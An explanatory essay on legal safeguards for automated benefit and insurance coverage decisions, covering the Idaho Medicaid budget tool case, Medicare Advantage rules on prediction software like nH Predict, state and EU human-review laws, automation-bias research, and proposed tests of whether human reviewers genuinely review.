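The Court also had other evidence that the procedure was reasonably fair. Before stopping payments, the agency told people its tentative conclusion and its reasons, summarised the evidence, and let them respond. Their representatives could read the whole file. A deployer that keeps its predictions and criteria secret can't rely on these safeguards when it asks a court to disregard a high reversal rate.

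The ruling was hard on people who had to wait for a hearing, a process that took more than a year in all. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

### When a general rule may decide

An individual determination doesn't have to settle every question from scratch. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) concerned Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a back condition. She qualified for disability benefits only if she could do neither her old job nor any other job that existed in significant numbers in the national economy.

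The government used to pay experts to testify about suitable jobs at each hearing, but critics found that the experts treated similar claimants inconsistently. In 1978 it replaced much of this testimony with tables, often called the grids. An official assesses a claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, then looks up whether the grid classifies someone with that combination as disabled. In Campbell's case, a judge found that she could do light work and, applying the grid, that she was not disabled.

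The Court upheld the grids. The number of light, unskilled jobs in the country is the same for every applicant, so the government could settle it once in a public rule. How much Campbell could lift was a fact about her, which an official had to decide on the evidence. Claimants could also show that the grid didn't describe them accurately, and judges were not to apply its age categories mechanically in borderline cases. According to the case summary in MassLegalServices' *Burgos Lopez V. Heckler*, serious pain can also prevent an official from relying on the grid alone, and the government must then carry out an "individualized analysis" of what the claimant can do.

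By analogy, software may estimate that patients with a certain injury stay in a nursing facility for 15 days on average, but a group average cannot establish whether a particular patient can get out of bed safely this morning. The grids had another advantage over a commercial prediction tool such as nH Predict, because the government had published them in a rulemaking in which people could challenge their accuracy. Few patients or doctors have had that chance with nH Predict.

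### Idaho's Medicaid budget tool

In an Idaho case, a court applied these principles to software. The state's Medicaid programme pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor visits each person and records what help they need, and a program called the budget tool turns this record into a yearly spending limit. For one woman, the tool started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation before making further adjustments.

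According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2015), Idaho changed the tool's weights, variables and starting amount in July 2011, and many people's budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but not the reason. Participants sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) explains that under Medicaid law such notices must give the reasons for the state's action. The participants' lawyers say in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* that an injunction in the case restored about $30 million of assistance a year.

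#### The tool's data and errors

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho examined the tool itself. Idaho started with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the others had identity numbers that matched nobody, or incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records. Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that Idaho had lost 66% of its original sample, which is close to the share of the remaining records lost after the first 1,300 were thrown out. Idaho lost 79% of all 3,512 records.

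Idaho replied that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. The judge was less concerned with the sample's size than with the many known errors, which suggested that there were others nobody had noticed and that the state had poor quality control. One region was also substantially underrepresented, and a larger sample with the same imbalance wouldn't have fixed that.

Idaho's own staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to as many as 10% or 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that an average can look adequate while hundreds of people go without enough support. Idaho had never checked how many budgets were too low. It also knew the tool needed recalculating every year and hadn't done it, although one manager said lawyers had advised the state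 to stop testing during the lawsuit.

#### What the court made of the 62%

Idaho once let a person reconsider the tool's figure. Before the state abolished this step, 62% of budgets went up after reconsideration. This figure is not the tool's error rate or the success rate at appeal hearings, which the opinion doesn't give. The opinion also doesn't report how many participants had their budgets reconsidered.

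The 62% reversal rate is compatible with the staff's much lower error estimates. Under the selection model used earlier, an error rate of 10–15% would produce a 62% reversal rate if people with inadequate budgets sought reconsideration about 9 to 15 times as often as people with adequate ones. Some increases may also have reflected new information or a generous reviewer.

Winmill wrote that the 62% and the other facts raised "serious questions" about the tool's reliability, but he didn't convert the figure into an error rate. He wrote that these questions made it vital that people could get mistakes corrected, and he then looked at how an appeal worked.

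One of two managers reviewed the file first and could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and participants who lost weren't told why. At a later hearing, the officer could send the case back but couldn't change the budget. Much of the assessment depended on a scoring booklet that the state barred from hearings because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. A difference of a few points in the booklet's scoring could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

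Most participants needed someone to appeal for them, and 859 had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could have prepared an appeal without a lot of help. When lawyers asked how the state made sure appeals were filed for such people if no one volunteered, the programme's manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

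The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating due process. He gave Idaho 90 days to submit plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", letting participants use the booklet in appeals, and finding each participant a competent representative before confirming a cut. He left the technical repairs to the two sides because their experts disagreed about them.

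The participants got a remedy without having to prove that Idaho changed the settings in 2011 to save money, or that it tolerated the tool's errors. The record supports the second claim more clearly, since staff expected the tool to fail hundreds of people and the state didn't count them.

Idaho later considered an assessment whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients see the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual from them throughout an appeal "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports. The Minnesota plaintiffs, who are suing a private company over a contract, have had less success in finding out how nH Predict works.

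### What Medicare Advantage insurers must consider

Medicare's regulations give similar protection to patients who get their Medicare coverage through a private insurer. Section 422.101(c), which CMS revised in 2023 for the 2024 plan year, requires an insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary to apply Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Under section 422.101(b)(6), the insurer may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the evidence behind them.

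The exception is open to dispute because it lets an insurer add criteria that interpret Medicare's more general provisions if it can show that their benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including delayed care. In comments on a later proposal, the American Hospital Association (AHA) supported clearer limits on these internal criteria.

The 2023 rule also covers patients already receiving treatment. Lipschutz explains that an approval must last as long as the treatment is medically necessary, judged by the coverage criteria, the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. He takes Acentra's figures on repeat notices as evidence that insurers still end coverage too early.

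CMS guidance issued in February 2024 describes software much like nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it can't end coverage on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient before sending a termination notice, and the patient must no longer qualify for that level of care when coverage ends. Software that decides coverage from a larger dataset, without regard to the patient's own records, doesn't comply.

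This makes some of the evidence in the UnitedHealth case easier to interpret. If coverage ended on the predicted date and nobody had reassessed the patient, the insurer broke the rule even if she was well enough to leave. A target for keeping stays close to the prediction isn't a violation by itself, but it matters if staff treated it as a reason to skip the reassessment or ignore its result.

#### Proposals since 2024

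In November 2024, CMS proposed guardrails for insurers' use of AI and clearer requirements for their internal criteria (CMS, 2024). The Trump administration left the AI provisions out of the final rule in April 2025. Patil and Graham (2025), in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, report that one of these provisions would have prohibited insurers from discriminating against members when using AI. The 2023 rule stayed in place, so insurers still had to make individual determinations.

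The final rule did strengthen appeals. The *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025) from SGO, a society of cancer specialists, notes that patients can appeal an adverse decision no matter when the insurer makes it, and that the insurer must notify both the patient and the provider. More of these decisions may therefore appear in the appeal figures, which would make rates before and after the change harder to compare.

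Later rules have focused on other matters. CMS proposed its 2027 rule in November 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *Highlights*, 2025), and the final version removed almost a dozen measures from the star ratings (Pifer Parduhn, *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 CMS proposed another overhaul, for 2028. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that it would cut payments to insurers by more than $100 billion over a decade. A summary in *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) mentions electronic prior authorization but no new requirement concerning human review or AI.

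The ratings could still affect appeals. The November proposal would base them on 15 measures. If losses before the independent reviewer no longer count toward the ratings, insurers will have less reason to concede cases early, and their reversal rates may fall. Someone who didn't know about the change could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in first decisions.

CMS checks compliance mainly through audits in which its staff read a sample of an insurer's decisions. A file containing a chart, a refusal letter and a doctor's signature may look proper. To find out whether a prediction decided the case, the auditor would also need to know what the tool predicted, when the doctor saw the prediction, and what instructions the insurer's staff received.

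### State laws on human review

Several US states now require a clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to do so. That person must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. AI used in the review can't base its conclusions solely on group data, and state regulators may inspect the AI.

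Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making decisions, wholly or partly, to refuse coverage for medical care. In Arizona, a law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws give regulators specific requirements to enforce, but published penalties under them are hard to find. California's law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the clinician to form a view before seeing the software's output.

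Federal law limits how many patients state AI laws reach. It overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage and generally keeps states from regulating the health plans that large employers fund themselves. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may discourage legislatures from passing more.

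### European rights to a human decision

European law gives people several rights to a human decision or an explanation, though they differ in what they cover.

| Law | What a person can demand | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human intervention in a significant decision made solely by automated means | May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act | A decision on a complaint that isn't made solely by software | February 2024 for most platforms |
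| Platform Work Directive | A human decision on closing or suspending a worker's account, with reasons and a review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | August 2026 under the original timetable |

The start date for the AI Act is less settled than the others because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

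In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The ruling narrowed a possible loophole for deployers, who might otherwise have avoided the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign off on them.

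That reasoning could apply to a contractor that predicts how long patients will need care for an insurer to act on. Under it, a score's influence on the decision matters more than who signs the letter. But the judges didn't say how closely outcomes must follow a score for a lender to count as drawing strongly on it, so someone has to measure that influence. In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough.

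The Platform Work Directive addresses the reviewer's position most directly. Companies that assign work through an app, such as delivery and taxi platforms, must give the staff who oversee automated decisions the training and authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline those staff for doing so. If a similar rule covered naviHealth, a manager couldn't lawfully punish a care coordinator for disregarding a prediction that was wrong for the patient.

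### Reviewers who sign what the software proposes

All these laws share the weakness that a reviewer can technically make every decision and still sign whatever the software proposes. Cigna's doctors could hardly avoid doing this when they handled bills in batches at 1.2 seconds each.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. If the program sorted 10% of people wrongly, staff corrected at most 6% of its mistakes, but if it sorted only 1% wrongly, they could have corrected up to 60%. A low rate of staff changes, like a high reversal rate, therefore can't be interpreted without an independent estimate of the errors.

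Experiments avoid this problem by controlling when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These were trained doctors looking at the scans themselves, so a medical licence and access to the records don't guarantee independent judgement.

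Reviewers don't always follow an automated recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what callers had told them and with the family's history. A nurse who has only a summary and two minutes has much less information to check a recommendation against.

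Reviewers who overrule software more often don't necessarily make better decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. If a rule required reviewers to depart from the software in 5% of cases, an insurer could comply by having them approve 5% of requests at random.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposed that agencies show that oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

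#### Evidence of real review

A regulator could ask a deployer for several kinds of evidence that reviewers are making decisions of their own.

| Evidence | What would suggest real review | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time and documents opened | Reviewers open the relevant notes and spend longer on difficult cases | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| Written reasons | Facts about the patient that the software didn't supply | Software can write convincing individual reasons |
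| Departures from the recommendation | More departures where the software is wrong | The total alone doesn't show which departures were correct |
| Staff targets | No penalty for a justified departure | Managers may apply pressure informally |
| Planted test cases | Reviewers catch most of the wrong recommendations | Reviewers may take more care if they recognise a test |

The reasons given in a refusal letter are weaker evidence of individual review than they used to be. When a person had to write each letter, a specific account of the patient's condition suggested that somebody had read the chart, but a language model can now produce such an account in seconds. Records of very short review times are hard to explain away, but long ones prove less.

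The strongest evidence would come from tests. A regulator could take 100 closed cases in which independent doctors agreed that the patient qualified for care, attach a recommendation to refuse to each, and mix them in with a reviewer's ordinary files. A reviewer who approves 90 is probably reading them, while one who approves ten adds very little to the recommendation. No patient would lose care, because the cases are closed.

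Another test would measure how strongly reviewers draw on the software, which matters under the SCHUFA ruling. Suppose an insurer randomly hides the recommendation in half of 2,000 requests, and reviewers refuse 80 requests where it is hidden and 140 where they can see it. Apart from chance, the recommendation caused the 60 additional refusals, even if a doctor signed every one and sincerely believes she wasn't influenced. Independent doctors could read the files in both groups to check how many refusals were wrong. If there were about 50 more wrongful refusals in the group where reviewers saw the recommendation, the software led reviewers into errors. If there were only five more, it mostly helped them find requests they should have refused.

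Reviewers may fail such tests because of the working conditions their managers set. An insurer could check by repeating the planted cases with ten minutes per file instead of two and no target tied to the prediction. If reviewers then caught 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations instead of ten, the time limit and target would account for most of the missed errors. Managers who saw that result and kept both in place could no longer blame the refusals on careless reviewers.
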